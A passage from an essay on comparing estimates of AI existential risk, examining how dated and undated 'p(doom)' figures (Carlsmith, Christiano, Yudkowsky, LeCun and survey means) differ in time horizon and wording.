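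The new wording also narrows what the time horizon covers. Unlike Carlsmith's date, Hadshar's phrase applies only to the development of sufficiently capable systems. The later claims, that these systems will seek power and disempower humanity, have no date. Someone who assigned a probability to her version would be answering a question much like the Future Fund's, with a vague arrival date and no deadline. To compare that probability with Carlsmith's 5%, they would have to choose a year and apply it to every step.

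Many estimates have no date, especially those quoted as "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven of these, from above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy down to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. Just before the list, it gives the 14.4% mean from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which does have a time horizon of 100 years.

The list gives Christiano's estimate as 46% but leaves out its ten-year window and the broad event it covered. This places him next to Holden Karnofsky, at 50%. If "doom" means an AI takeover, the relevant figure is Christiano's 22%, which would place him next to Yoshua Bengio, at 20%.

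Undated questions count slow catastrophes and late arrivals, so they suit someone who wants to know the total stakes. They also allow comparisons between groups who answer the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, which adapted the undated question AI researchers had answered in 2023. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. Neither question had a deadline, so a difference in stated horizon can't explain the gap. It might be explained by other differences: the audience had chosen to attend the event, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. The Harvard question also added a condition that AI development continues "unimpeded", which would tend to raise the answers.

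An undated estimate still sets an upper limit on the risk by any given year. LeCun must put the risk by 2070 below 0.01% too, so he disagrees with Carlsmith whatever timing he has in mind. We can't tell from Yudkowsky's figure whether he disagrees with Carlsmith about 2070, because someone who is 95% sure of eventual doom could put the risk by then at 90% or at 5%.
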